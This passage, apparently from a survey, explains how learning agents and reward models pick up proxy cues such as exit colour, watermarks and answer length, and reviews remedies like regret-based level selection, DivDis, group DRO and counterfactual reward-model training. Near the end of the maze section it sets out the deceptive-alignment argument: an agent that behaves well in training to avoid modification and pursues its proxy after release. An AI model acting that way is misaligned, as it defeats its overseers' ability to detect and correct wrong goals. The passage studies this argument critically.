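| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% | Every version succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
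| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% | Succeeded at some shares where domain randomization failed |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% | ACCEL succeeded at every positive share with exact regret, but did worse than domain randomization with estimated regret |

ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks, even when only one level in 100,000 was an exception, the lowest positive share tested. Level replay with estimated regret was generally the least robust of the selection methods. Every method trained on fewer exceptions as they became rarer in the generator's output. The theorem sets no lower limit on the share, so this decline shows how far the methods are from the ideal opponent.

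All the methods had the same number of training steps, but selection used additional steps to score levels. In the cheese tasks, a selection run took about 80 minutes instead of 40. The extra computation doesn't explain selection's advantage in Cheese on a Dish, where domain randomization fell short at the lowest shares even with more than seven times as many training steps.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one maze from Cheese in the Corner and moved the cheese to each of 122 squares, leaving the walls and the starting point unchanged. Agents trained with a more advanced method or a larger share of exceptions reached the cheese in more positions, but even some of the successful agents failed to reach it in others. The test used only one agent per setting, so it is weak evidence of how common these failures are.

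The type of edit made a large difference to ACCEL. In one variant, the last edit in each sequence put the cheese back in the corner, except with a probability equal to the original rate of exceptions. Most copies of an exception therefore became ordinary levels, and the method was less robust. In another variant, the last edit always moved the cheese to a random square, and ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even when the generator produced no exceptions. But a designer who allows such an edit has already decided that the cheese's position may change, and could have randomized it in the generator.

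### When the regret estimate is wrong

The practical method fails in Keys and Chests because it uses the highest reward the agent has earned so far in a level as its estimate of the best possible reward. If the agent has never done well in a level, that estimate is low, and so is the estimated regret. In the green-exit mazes, a colour-seeker that has never reached a particular grey exit has a highest reward and a latest reward of 0, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 1. The estimated regret can rise only after the agent has reached the exit by accident.

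A mouse can easily run into the cheese by accident, but an agent is unlikely to get a high reward by chance in a level with only three chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that this led both methods to wrongly favour other levels, and that it affected ACCEL more than level replay because ACCEL also makes copies of the levels it selects. They argue elsewhere that regret-based training should improve as AI systems become more capable, since a stronger opponent will be better at finding or constructing rare levels. The results in Keys and Chests show that this improvement also depends on good estimates of regret, because ACCEL, the more flexible method, did worse there than level replay.

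Regret estimates can also be too high. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes misestimated regret as a fundamental challenge for this kind of training, and warns that selection can favour tasks in which an agent does badly only because of randomness. For example, a single lucky attempt could raise the highest reward on a task above what any policy earns on average. The task would then seem to have high regret however well the agent played.

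Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the estimates in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, using mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes, the agent can walk straight to the goal, and only a small share require it to fetch the key first. Level replay did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key when it used either of two common regret estimates, one of which also relies on the highest reward so far.

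Mead and colleagues propose estimating regret from the critic's predictions. The estimate is roughly the difference between the highest reward the critic predicted at any point on the agent's path and the reward the agent went on to get. If the critic predicts 0.9 as the agent approaches an object and no reward follows, the estimated regret is about 0.9. Level replay did much better with this estimate and outperformed the other existing methods they tested.

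This could suit the green-exit mazes, because a critic that has learned to value green would predict more reward than the agent receives at every green apple. But Mead and colleagues set a level's score to zero if the agent has never solved it, to avoid selecting unsolvable mazes. A maze with a grey exit that the colour-seeker had never reached would therefore score zero and still be missed. They did not test goal misgeneralization, so it is unknown how well their estimate would work against a proxy goal.

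Their results also suggest that selection gets harder in larger environments. When they enlarged the training mazes from 13 × 13 to 17 × 17 and 21 × 21 squares, level replay and ACCEL performed much worse than a method that trains a second network to build the maze while the agent explores it. This network learns to build levels with high regret, so the method doesn't rely on useful mazes appearing by chance. However, training with it took about four times as long.

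### What the guarantee assumes

Theorem 2 covers only the levels that the opponent can choose. If the generator has no setting for the colour of an exit, the opponent can't produce a grey exit by rearranging the walls. An agent that follows green then has zero regret in every available level, so it satisfies the minimax condition. The designer doesn't need to know that colour is the proxy, but has to supply a set of levels in which colour can vary.

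The reward also has to be correct in the exceptions, where the designer is least likely to have checked it. Suppose the code rewards green paint instead of exits. An agent that correctly ignored a green apple and went to a grey exit would have a regret of 1, so the program would repeatedly select this maze, and the agent would learn to go to the apple. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in unusual cases. They suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels and look for ways to encourage safe behaviour there.

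## When does decorrelation fail?

Regret-based selection, reweighting and invariant risk minimization all fail if every exit in the available data is green. A few exits of other colors may not be enough either, because a large network can fit them one by one and keep using color as a proxy for everything else. If the network stops using one proxy, it may rely more on another.

### A watermark on cardboard boxes

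In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) reported discovering a proxy feature in ImageNet. Many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the validation images of cartons has one. ResNet-50, a standard image network, correctly classified only 48% of the validation images of cartons, compared with 76% of all validation images.

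The researchers then added a transparent watermark to every validation image. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across all the models they tested was 10.7 percentage points. Larger data sets reduced the problem, but models trained on hundreds of millions of web images or more were still 12 to 16 points better at recognizing cartons when the watermark was present, probably because many cartons on the web have one.

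*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes a search that found 322 misleading features in ImageNet, including ones for freight cars and koalas that an earlier search had missed.

A generated maze has far fewer properties than a photograph, but its designer can still miss one. The drawing code might place every exit one pixel lower than the wall around it. Randomising colour, position and frame independently would leave this offset in every level, and an agent could learn to look for it.

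*Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal* proposes a method that first identifies the relevant proxies, or shortcuts, and then uses them to build a more robust model. But Li and colleagues note that removing shortcuts is theoretically impossible without some inductive bias, because the data alone do not show which features are misleading.

### Learning two answers at once

Another approach is to accept that several rules fit the training data and to learn more than one of them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes a method for doing this with classifiers, called DivDis. It needs labelled training data and unlabelled examples from the situations where the classifier will be used.

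Suppose a classifier has to tell exits from dead ends, and every exit in the labelled pictures is green. The unlabelled pictures include grey exits and green dead ends. DivDis trains one network with two output heads, and both must classify the labelled pictures correctly. On the unlabelled pictures, training pushes the heads' answers towards statistical independence. The quantity it minimizes is

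label losses + λ₁ × mutual information between the heads + λ₂ × mismatch in label proportions

Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. The last term stops a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled picture, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts.

Rewarding disagreement alone would not force the second head to use a different feature. If the first head used colour, the second could give the opposite answer on every unlabelled picture while still using colour. If each head gives both answers equally often, two heads that always disagree share one bit of information, the same as two heads that always agree. A head that uses colour and a head that uses shape share no information if colour and shape are independent in the unlabelled pictures.

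The program then picks the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels them. The program keeps the head that gets more of them right. A single picture of a grey exit could be enough to reject the colour head.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on the images that combine a digit with a vehicle, where ordinary networks had relied entirely on the digit. The digit predicted the label perfectly in training but not in the unlabelled set. Standard methods did no better than chance on new combinations, while DivDis was right more than 75% of the time. One label was enough to choose the better head.

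Another experiment used photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In the training set, every bird was on its usual background. The table shows each method's accuracy on its worst group, the combination of bird and background where it was least accurate.

| Method, with two heads or two networks | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two networks trained independently | 34.8% |
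| The same, then keeping the better one | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Training several networks is not enough, because they tend to learn the same easy feature. DivDis did better with four extra labels than two other methods did with 128. One added the extra examples to ordinary training, and the other used them to retrain the network's last layer.

The results were worse for hair colour in the celebrity photographs, where the training data contained exceptions to the correlation. DivDis reached 55.0% accuracy on the worst group. A competing method reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned it using group labels, but only 40.6% when they tuned it for average accuracy.

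DivDis doesn't require the designer to name the proxy, but the proxy must vary in the unlabelled data. If every available picture shows a green exit, a colour head and a shape head give identical answers, and the method has no basis for separating them. Stuart Armstrong's concept extrapolation similarly aims to produce several ways of extending a concept beyond its training examples and then choose between them. Agents are also harder to handle than classifiers, because each action changes what the agent sees next, and Lee and colleagues tested only classifiers.

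### Asking for help

An agent could instead ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level and an expert agent with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent in 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose the action.

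The agent asked for help when it was unsure, for example when the probability of its most likely action was unusually low. The researchers set the threshold from its behaviour in training, so if they chose the 20th percentile of those probabilities, it asked at about 20% of steps. They tried five measures of uncertainty, and with each one the agent got the coin more often than without help.

But it mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had run past the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, which was the real difference from training. This suggests the network was confident in its proxy goal and became unsure only when the level didn't end.

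The researchers then used an anomaly detector, a program that scores how much a new image differs from the training images. It did better, especially when it received the agent's internal features instead of the screen. But an agent that asked for help at random moments did about as well as the anomaly detector and significantly better than the five measures of uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests help because many come early in the level, while the expert can still guide the agent to the coin.

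To find out how much better the agent could get at asking for help, the researchers trained an extra network directly on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. This is unrealistic as a remedy, but it shows what is possible with the available information. One version received the screen image and the other received features from the agent's second-to-last layer. Both did much better than asking at random.

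| Input to the extra network | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The version with the screen image learned to make requests when the coin appeared. The other version made requests near ledges, where the coin often was, and these did not seem to depend on the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state "does not represent the coin at all". The evidence does not establish this, because the coin could affect earlier layers, and requests near ledges worked so well that detecting coins would have helped the extra network little. The invisible-coin comparison by Langosco and colleagues also suggests that the coin has some influence. A linear probe for the coin would test the claim more directly.

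The practical problem remains even if some trace of the coin exists. An agent can ask about a grey exit only if the greyness affects something it uses to decide whether to ask. Training on green exits does not reward it for keeping information about exit color.

### When weights stop mattering

If the designer did list colour and the fixed set of pictures or mazes contains exceptions, giving those exceptions more weight should increase their influence on a network at first. Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that this effect fades as training continues.

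In one experiment, networks learned to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each. In some runs a mistake on a dog counted up to 256 times as much as a mistake on a cat, and in others the reverse. Early in training, this weighting strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number had no clear relation to the weighting. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a given test image, which was no worse than the 78% agreement between models that differed only in their random seed.

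The maximum-margin solution explains why this might happen. In the two-weight example, that solution was the same for one exception as for a thousand, so counting an exception five times as much would not change it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a formal account along these lines. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the weights had a strong effect early in training, which then disappeared.

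The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments on a sentence-pair task, the most heavily weighted models took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, although people usually train that kind of model for three or four. Weights may therefore still work in short training runs. They also kept some effect in a residual network, a deeper design, unless Byrd and Lipton removed its batch normalization, a step that rescales the activations between layers.

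In the two-weight example, the limit was harmless because colour ended up with no influence once there were any exceptions. A large network can instead memorize the exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) propose in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that training favours the solution that memorizes the fewest examples.

Suppose 1,000 pictures include 20 exceptions, and the shape of the opening is too blurred to make out in 200 of the pictures. A network that relies on colour has to memorize the 20 exceptions, while one that relies on shape has to memorize the 200 blurred pictures. Changing the weight of each exception doesn't change these counts, so relying on colour still requires less memorization.

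Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with many irrelevant inputs it can use to memorize training examples. If exceptions make up at most about one in 2,000 examples and the proxy is much less noisy than the true feature, a large enough model misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group. Under similar conditions, a model without the irrelevant inputs can misclassify less than a quarter of that group.

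Experiments showed the same pattern. One, on the celebrity photographs, gave rare groups more weight and varied the width of the network. The narrowest network had an error of 25.6% on the worst group. The widest networks fitted every training image and had a lower average error, but their error on the worst group was over 60%.

Memorizing the exceptions is mainly a problem with fixed data sets. If a designer repeats the same 100 exceptions thousands of times, the model can memorize them. Giving an agent a new maze for every attempt prevents this, because it never meets the same exception twice.

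### Stronger penalties and smaller data sets

If importance weights lose their effect because the network fits every example, a penalty on large parameters (L2 regularization) can help. It forces the network to accept some errors, and the importance weights then influence which ones. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization restored part of the effect, while dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, did not. They were uneasy about relying on the penalty because its strength then determines how much the importance weights count, and the two have no obvious connection.

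In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues combined regularization with group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. It does this by repeatedly shifting weight during training to the groups with high loss. They tested the combination on the celebrity photographs, on the birds with a few exceptions left in, and on sentence pairs in which words like "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

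| Method | Celebrities | Birds | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full training | 41.1 | 60.0 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, full training | 41.1 | 76.9 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 25.0 | 6.7 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 88.3 | 86.0 | 77.7 |

With full training, every group's training loss is close to zero, so the loss no longer singles out the worst group. The paper states that group DRO doesn't improve results here, but its results on the bird images show a gain of almost 17 points. Early stopping helped only when combined with group DRO. Strong L2 penalties gave similar results on the two image tasks but did not help with the sentence pairs.

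In a separate comparison with tuned penalties and stopping times, drawing all groups equally often raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 83.3% on the celebrity data and from 63.7% to 88.0% on the bird data, but lowered it from 66.4% to 64.8% on the sentence pairs. So weighting groups this way can work in a regularized network, but not reliably. The researchers also chose when to stop training based on worst-group accuracy in a validation set, which requires knowing the groups.

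Alternatively, the designer can discard ordinary examples until all groups are the same size. Unlike reweighting, this changes how much the network has to memorize. If the 1,000 pictures are cut to the 20 exceptions and 20 ordinary ones, a network that relies on colour still has to memorize the 20 exceptions, while one that relies on shape now has to memorize only about eight pictures.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues did this with the celebrity photographs and kept only 3.4% of them. A large network trained on this subset had an error of 15.1% on the worst group, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained on the full weighted set. The average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. Byrd and Lipton likewise found that removing images changed a network's predictions when weighting did not. For a large network, 40 balanced pictures may therefore be more useful than 1,000 weighted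 ones, even though the weighted ones have a larger effective sample size.

These remedies can lower the average score. Group DRO reduced average accuracy on the birds from 97.0% to 93.5%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that such a trade-off exists in a regression model, where relying on a misleading feature can improve performance on data like the training data. A designer who picks the model with the best ordinary test score may therefore reject the one that no longer relies on the proxy.

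### Retraining the last layer

Small balanced sets suit a method that takes less compute. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes training a network in the ordinary way, freezing everything except the last layer, and retraining that layer on a small set with groups of equal size. The idea is that ordinary training already produces good features for both the proxy and the real object, and only the last layer gives the proxy too much influence.

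Evidence that last-layer re-training is enough to make a model robust to spurious correlations is mixed. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can raise accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to misleading features. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, where the training data contained no exceptions to the correlation, it made better use of a few extra labels than ordinary training did but performed much worse than DivDis.

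The method can work only if the frozen layers contain the right feature. Similarly, Hüyük and colleagues found that retraining the decision part of maze agents recovered little if the first part had never learned to recognize the door. The CoinRun agent may be another such case, because the extra network that received its internal features learned to request help near ledges rather than at the coin.

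### Removing one proxy can strengthen another

If maze exits are always green and always in the same corner, an agent that can no longer use colour may rely on the corner instead. Li and colleagues measured this kind of shift in a network trained to tell images of city cars, such as sedans, from images of country cars, such as trucks. Each image also had a background and a second object, such as an alley and a fire hydrant, or a forest road and a cow. The background and the object each matched the type of car in 95% of training images, independently of one another.

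The researchers then applied several remedies that used labels for only one of the two cues. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when one cue was unusual and the other was normal. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Method | Correcting for background: unusual background | Correcting for background: unusual object | Correcting for object: unusual background | Correcting for object: unusual object |
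|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (no correction) | 14.6 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 11.0 |
| Group DRO | 4.2 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 0.5 |
| Balanced subset | −1.3 | 36.4 | 60.2 | −2.5 |
| Last-layer retraining | 9.8 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 8.6 |

Every remedy reduced reliance on the cue it corrected for but increased reliance on the other. With balanced subsets, the accuracy drop for the other cue was three to four times as large as in ordinary training. Last-layer retraining increased that drop by only about a fifth, but it also reduced reliance on the corrected cue the least.

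Balanced subsets may have done so badly because balancing one feature discards most of the exceptions to the other. Of every 1,000 training images, 50 have an unusual background and 50 have an unusual object. Balancing the backgrounds keeps the 50 images with an unusual background and 50 others, and only about five of these 100 images have an unusual object. The object still predicts the type of car 95% of the time, and the network could easily memorize the five exceptions.

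Balancing both cues avoids the shift, but the rarest combinations limit the balanced subset to about 1% of the training set. The drops were then only 4.7 and 0.3 points, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 97.6% to 71.1%.

Methods that guess the cue also increased the drop for one cue when they corrected for another. One of them uses a briefly trained reference network to infer which images contain a misleading cue. After one pass through the data, that network relied mainly on the background, so the method corrected for background and the drop for unusual objects rose to 24.7 points. After two passes, the network relied more on the object, so the method reduced the drop for objects to 6.8 points but raised the drop for backgrounds to 21.5 points.

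*MiMu* (2025) reports a related effect with backgrounds and watermarks. When both cues were available, the model relied less on the background than when it had the background alone, and its performance usually lay between the results for each single cue. This is consistent with gradient starvation. If that is the cause, removing the stronger cue would leave more of the error for the weaker one to reduce.

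Li and colleagues' own remedy is to train a separate last layer for each kind of altered image, such as images with swapped backgrounds, and an extra classifier to set how much weight each layer gets. The accuracy drops fell to 2.1 points for backgrounds and 2.7 for objects, with 96.7% accuracy on ordinary images. The designer still has to name both cues, so the method would not have revealed the watermark on the cartons.

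None of these experiments used agents, but they suggest that after correcting for colour in a maze, a designer should test position again, even if the agent did not rely on it before. The designer should also test again for goals from earlier training, since these can persist after the agent learns a new one.

### Features that never change in training

Reweighting the training levels cannot balance a feature that has the same value in all of them, because there are no levels with a different value to weight. For example, training takes place before the system's release, so the real date is always earlier than the release date. Similarly, the algorithm may change the network after every training attempt.

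A policy can condition on a feature that is constant throughout training, even though that feature, unlike a proxy such as colour, can't predict which actions bring reward. For example, all training happens before the release date, so a policy that goes to the exit before that date and to green things afterwards earns exactly as much in training as one that always goes to the exit. This is true even if the designer has fully decorrelated colour from exits and included thousands of grey exits.

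It is less clear why training would produce such a policy. Suppose a network has a unit that becomes active only after the release date and then steers the agent towards green. A standard unit that outputs zero throughout training gets no updates from the reward, so the reward would neither build nor remove it. A penalty on large weights would gradually shrink it.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a way in which the change could arise without a dormant unit. They define a deceptively aligned model as a learned optimizer whose own objective differs from the training objective, but which has enough information about the training objective to appear better suited to it than it is. In the maze, the argument would run as follows:

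1. The agent learns to plan towards green things, and its objective also covers green things it could reach in later attempts.
2. It acquires a model of its training, which predicts that going to a green apple instead of the exit would lead the algorithm to change its objective.
3. Going to the exit during training is then the best plan for reaching more green things later.
4. Once training ends, this reason disappears and the agent goes to the green things.

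Such an agent would pass every test with a grey exit as long as it predicted that training would change it if it failed. Training on more exceptions to the correlation would not correct the agent, because it loses no reward on them. The computation that produces the good behaviour is also active at every step, so training would not tend to remove it.

One objection is that this requires much more than a proxy feature. The agent must also plan, have an objective that extends beyond the current attempt, and represent its own training. The CoinRun and maze agents of Langosco and colleagues don't remember the previous screen. Their failures show that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but they are not evidence that an agent would meet these other requirements.

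A second objection is that an exit-seeker is simpler than a deceptive agent. The deceptive agent needs everything an exit-seeker needs to reach exits, plus a model of training and a reason to use it, so inductive bias might favour the exit-seeker. Defenders can reply that only one objective is the intended one, while many others would lead to the same behaviour under these conditions. Neither argument settles how likely training is to produce a deceptive agent, because both depend on how much simplicity affects the outcome of training relative to the number of possible solutions.

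A network can detect training only through signs in its input, such as a date or a familiar kind of maze, and the designer can vary these. Showing false dates would make the date useless as a condition, and mazes recorded after release could go into the next round of training. This can work for any sign the designer has thought of, but a sign nobody listed would stay constant, like the watermark in the carton images.

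### When the exceptions carry the wrong reward

Decorrelation also works only if the reward is correct in the exceptions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 mazes have a grey exit and a green object elsewhere, and in 11 of these a bug gives the reward at the green object instead of the exit. The exit-seeker earns 980 + 9 = 989 and the colour-seeker earns 980 + 11 = 991, so training favours the wrong policy.

The bug affects only 1.1% of the mazes, so a designer who checks 50 at random has about a 57% chance of finding no mistake. Reweighting the exceptions and the ordinary mazes to a total weight of 500 each changes the scores to 725 and 775, which increases the colour-seeker's lead from 2 to 50.

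A network that can fit every training example will also fit the mislabeled ones. When Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of their cat and dog images the wrong label, the network could still fit the whole training set, and the importance weights still had little effect. They didn't test label errors concentrated in rare cases, which would be more dangerous here.

The best reply is to check the exceptions separately, since there are so few of them. This is easier with methods that need only a handful of labels. DivDis normally used 16 labels to choose between its two heads. If the heads disagreed on all 16 pictures and each label had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the worse head would tie or win less than once in 10,000 times. But a bug in the reward code can give the same wrong answer for all 16, so someone has to decide what should count as success in those mazes without relying on the code.

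## Do language models learn contingent cues too?

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. They then fine-tune it on smaller data sets to shape its behaviour. These data sets have accidental regularities too, so a language model could learn a cue much as a maze agent learns the colour of the exit. The cue researchers have studied most closely is answer length.

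### Learning a reward from pairs of answers

No simple program can check whether an answer to an open question is helpful. Developers therefore collect pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the better one, and train a separate network, the reward model, to score answers. If the two answers have scores *R*₁ and *R*₂, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer the first is

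P = e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

If two answers score 1.2 and 0.2, the first has a 73% probability of being preferred. Training adjusts the reward model so that the preferred answers get high probabilities. The developer then fine-tunes the language model by reinforcement learning, often with PPO, to produce answers with high scores. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from the original.

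Suppose people prefer complete answers, and complete answers are usually longer. Both completeness and length then predict the label, so the reward model may learn to score length. This is the same mistake as a classifier relying on colour. The language model's case is different, because long answers do earn it more reward. By Langosco and colleagues' practical check, its long answers indicate a misspecified reward, and the misgeneralization happened earlier, in the reward model.

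### How much of the gain was length?

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of length on three data sets, using language models of 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. WebGPT contains answers that people compared, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model wrote both a better and a worse reply, as instructed.

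| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The last row comes from sorting answers into 20-token bands by length and comparing rewards before and after PPO within each band. If PPO had only made answers longer, the reward within a band would not have changed. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training fell into the same band. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the lengths stayed closer together, and the share of the reward gain not due to length was 15%. On Stack, answers were already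 close to the length limit, so PPO could raise the reward less by lengthening them.

In the WebGPT data, the longer answer won only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the scores of the reward model trained on it followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models' predictions remained uncertain for most training pairs. Confident predictions usually favoured the longer answer, even in pairs where this was wrong. Length seems to be an easy feature that reward models rely on when better features are hard to learn, as image classifiers did with colour.

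They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Answers from the model trained this way beat the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, against 58% and 63% after ordinary PPO. The judges were language models, which may favour longer answers. But length can't explain the whole result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave even longer answers on both data sets and won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD.

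Singhal and colleagues then discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. This removed the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT and Stack, but on RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy also dropped to 52.6%, barely above chance. On Stack, however, PPO with the balanced reward model produced answers that were shorter than the original model's and beat those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. Balancing can therefore work when the data contain something other than length that the reward model can learn.

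### Is length a contingent cue?

The equivalent of the repainting test for text would be to lengthen an answer without changing its quality. This is much harder than repainting an exit, because an extra sentence may add a useful fact or make the answer harder to find.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to separate length from quality. In its original comparisons, the output built to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of cases, and human judges picked it 66.9% of the time. The researchers then generated new versions with the lengths reversed and asked the judges to compare them again. They concede that this still doesn't isolate length, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and rewriting to a word count may change the quality.

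For the same reason, a raw correlation between reward and length is weak evidence of a fault. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 before any correction, but this might be because good answers are longer on average. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), reward models favoured the longer option in a test of utilitarian judgement, and ten extra tokens multiplied the odds of choosing an option by two to four. Yet adjusting the results to equal length changed accuracy by no more than 0.03. A model can rely on length without doing much worse on a test where length rarely points to the wrong answer.

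A length bias can also favor shorter text. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found that automatic measures of translation quality give longer translations lower scores than they deserve.

### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to a repainting test. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. Rewriting can change an answer in other ways, so they had the model rewrite the result back and compared the two rewrites, which should share any general effect of rewriting. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgements per pair.

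Four reward models trained on the same public data preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time and the list version 89.5% of the time. People also liked the lists, so the models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of list pairs, compared with more than 50% of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Across all five features, the disagreement rate was 39.4%.

Part of the cause was visible in the training data. When only one answer in a pair used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between a feature and the preferred answer averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so the models favoured features that people, on average, slightly disliked.

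These rewrites don't perfectly isolate one feature. In the published example for length, a plain sentence about exercise becomes longer but also gains technical words and a recommended daily duration. The test for length may therefore have also measured the effects of jargon and added content.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used rewrites as new training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the label. Fine-tuning on these pairs lowered average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and barely changed results on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute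 to overcorrection.

The new pairs are likely to cause overcorrection because any list in them is always in the losing answer. Lists now predict rejection, much as green came to mark the false opening when the exceptions had too much weight. A neutral set would also include pairs in which the better answer has the list.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid naming the misleading features at all. They ask a language model which qualities matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, and have it rewrite an answer to make one of them better or worse. These pairs teach the reward model to respond to quality. To make it ignore everything else, they take two answers and attach them to an unrelated question. If a long and a short answer about exercise both follow a question about the capital of Peru, both are useless, and the pair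 gets the label "tie". The loss for a tie is

−½ × [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)). The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. A reward model that scores length loses on such pairs whichever answer is longer. In maze terms, this is like showing the agent a green dead end and a grey one and rewarding neither.

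With a 9-billion-parameter base model that compared answers in pairs, the new method reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, versus 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for an earlier augmentation method. It also did better than the earlier method on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that preserve meaning, but its accuracy on difficult chat questions was lower in several comparisons. Srivastava and colleagues did not vary length on its own, so their results support the general approach more than any claim about length.

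Reweighting is possible too, because preference data contain many pairs in which the shorter answer won. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweighted 74,508 preference pairs to reduce bias in a reward model. Length was the most prominent surface feature in the resulting weights, and reweighting by length alone also improved accuracy on the hard test items. But the correlation between weight and length was −0.228, so length accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the weights.

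### Shorter answers that were more confident

Correcting for length can strengthen another cue, just as correcting for background did in the car photographs. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a language model of 3 billion parameters on the reward

reward model's score − λ × number of tokens / 100

They compared λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. As λ rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

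Their explanation is that cautious phrases make answers longer and that reward models score confident answers higher, so leaving out the caution raises the reward in two ways. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that overconfidence made the answers less accurate. The length penalty may also have removed reasoning that helped the model find the right answer.

A test on a fixed set of answers can miss this problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can reliably tell a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or makes the model worse, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in it. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, which differ only in the language model at the start of training. All scores on the test answers are identical across the four cases, but training leads to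 a different outcome in each. The held-out mazes with green exits had a similar weakness.

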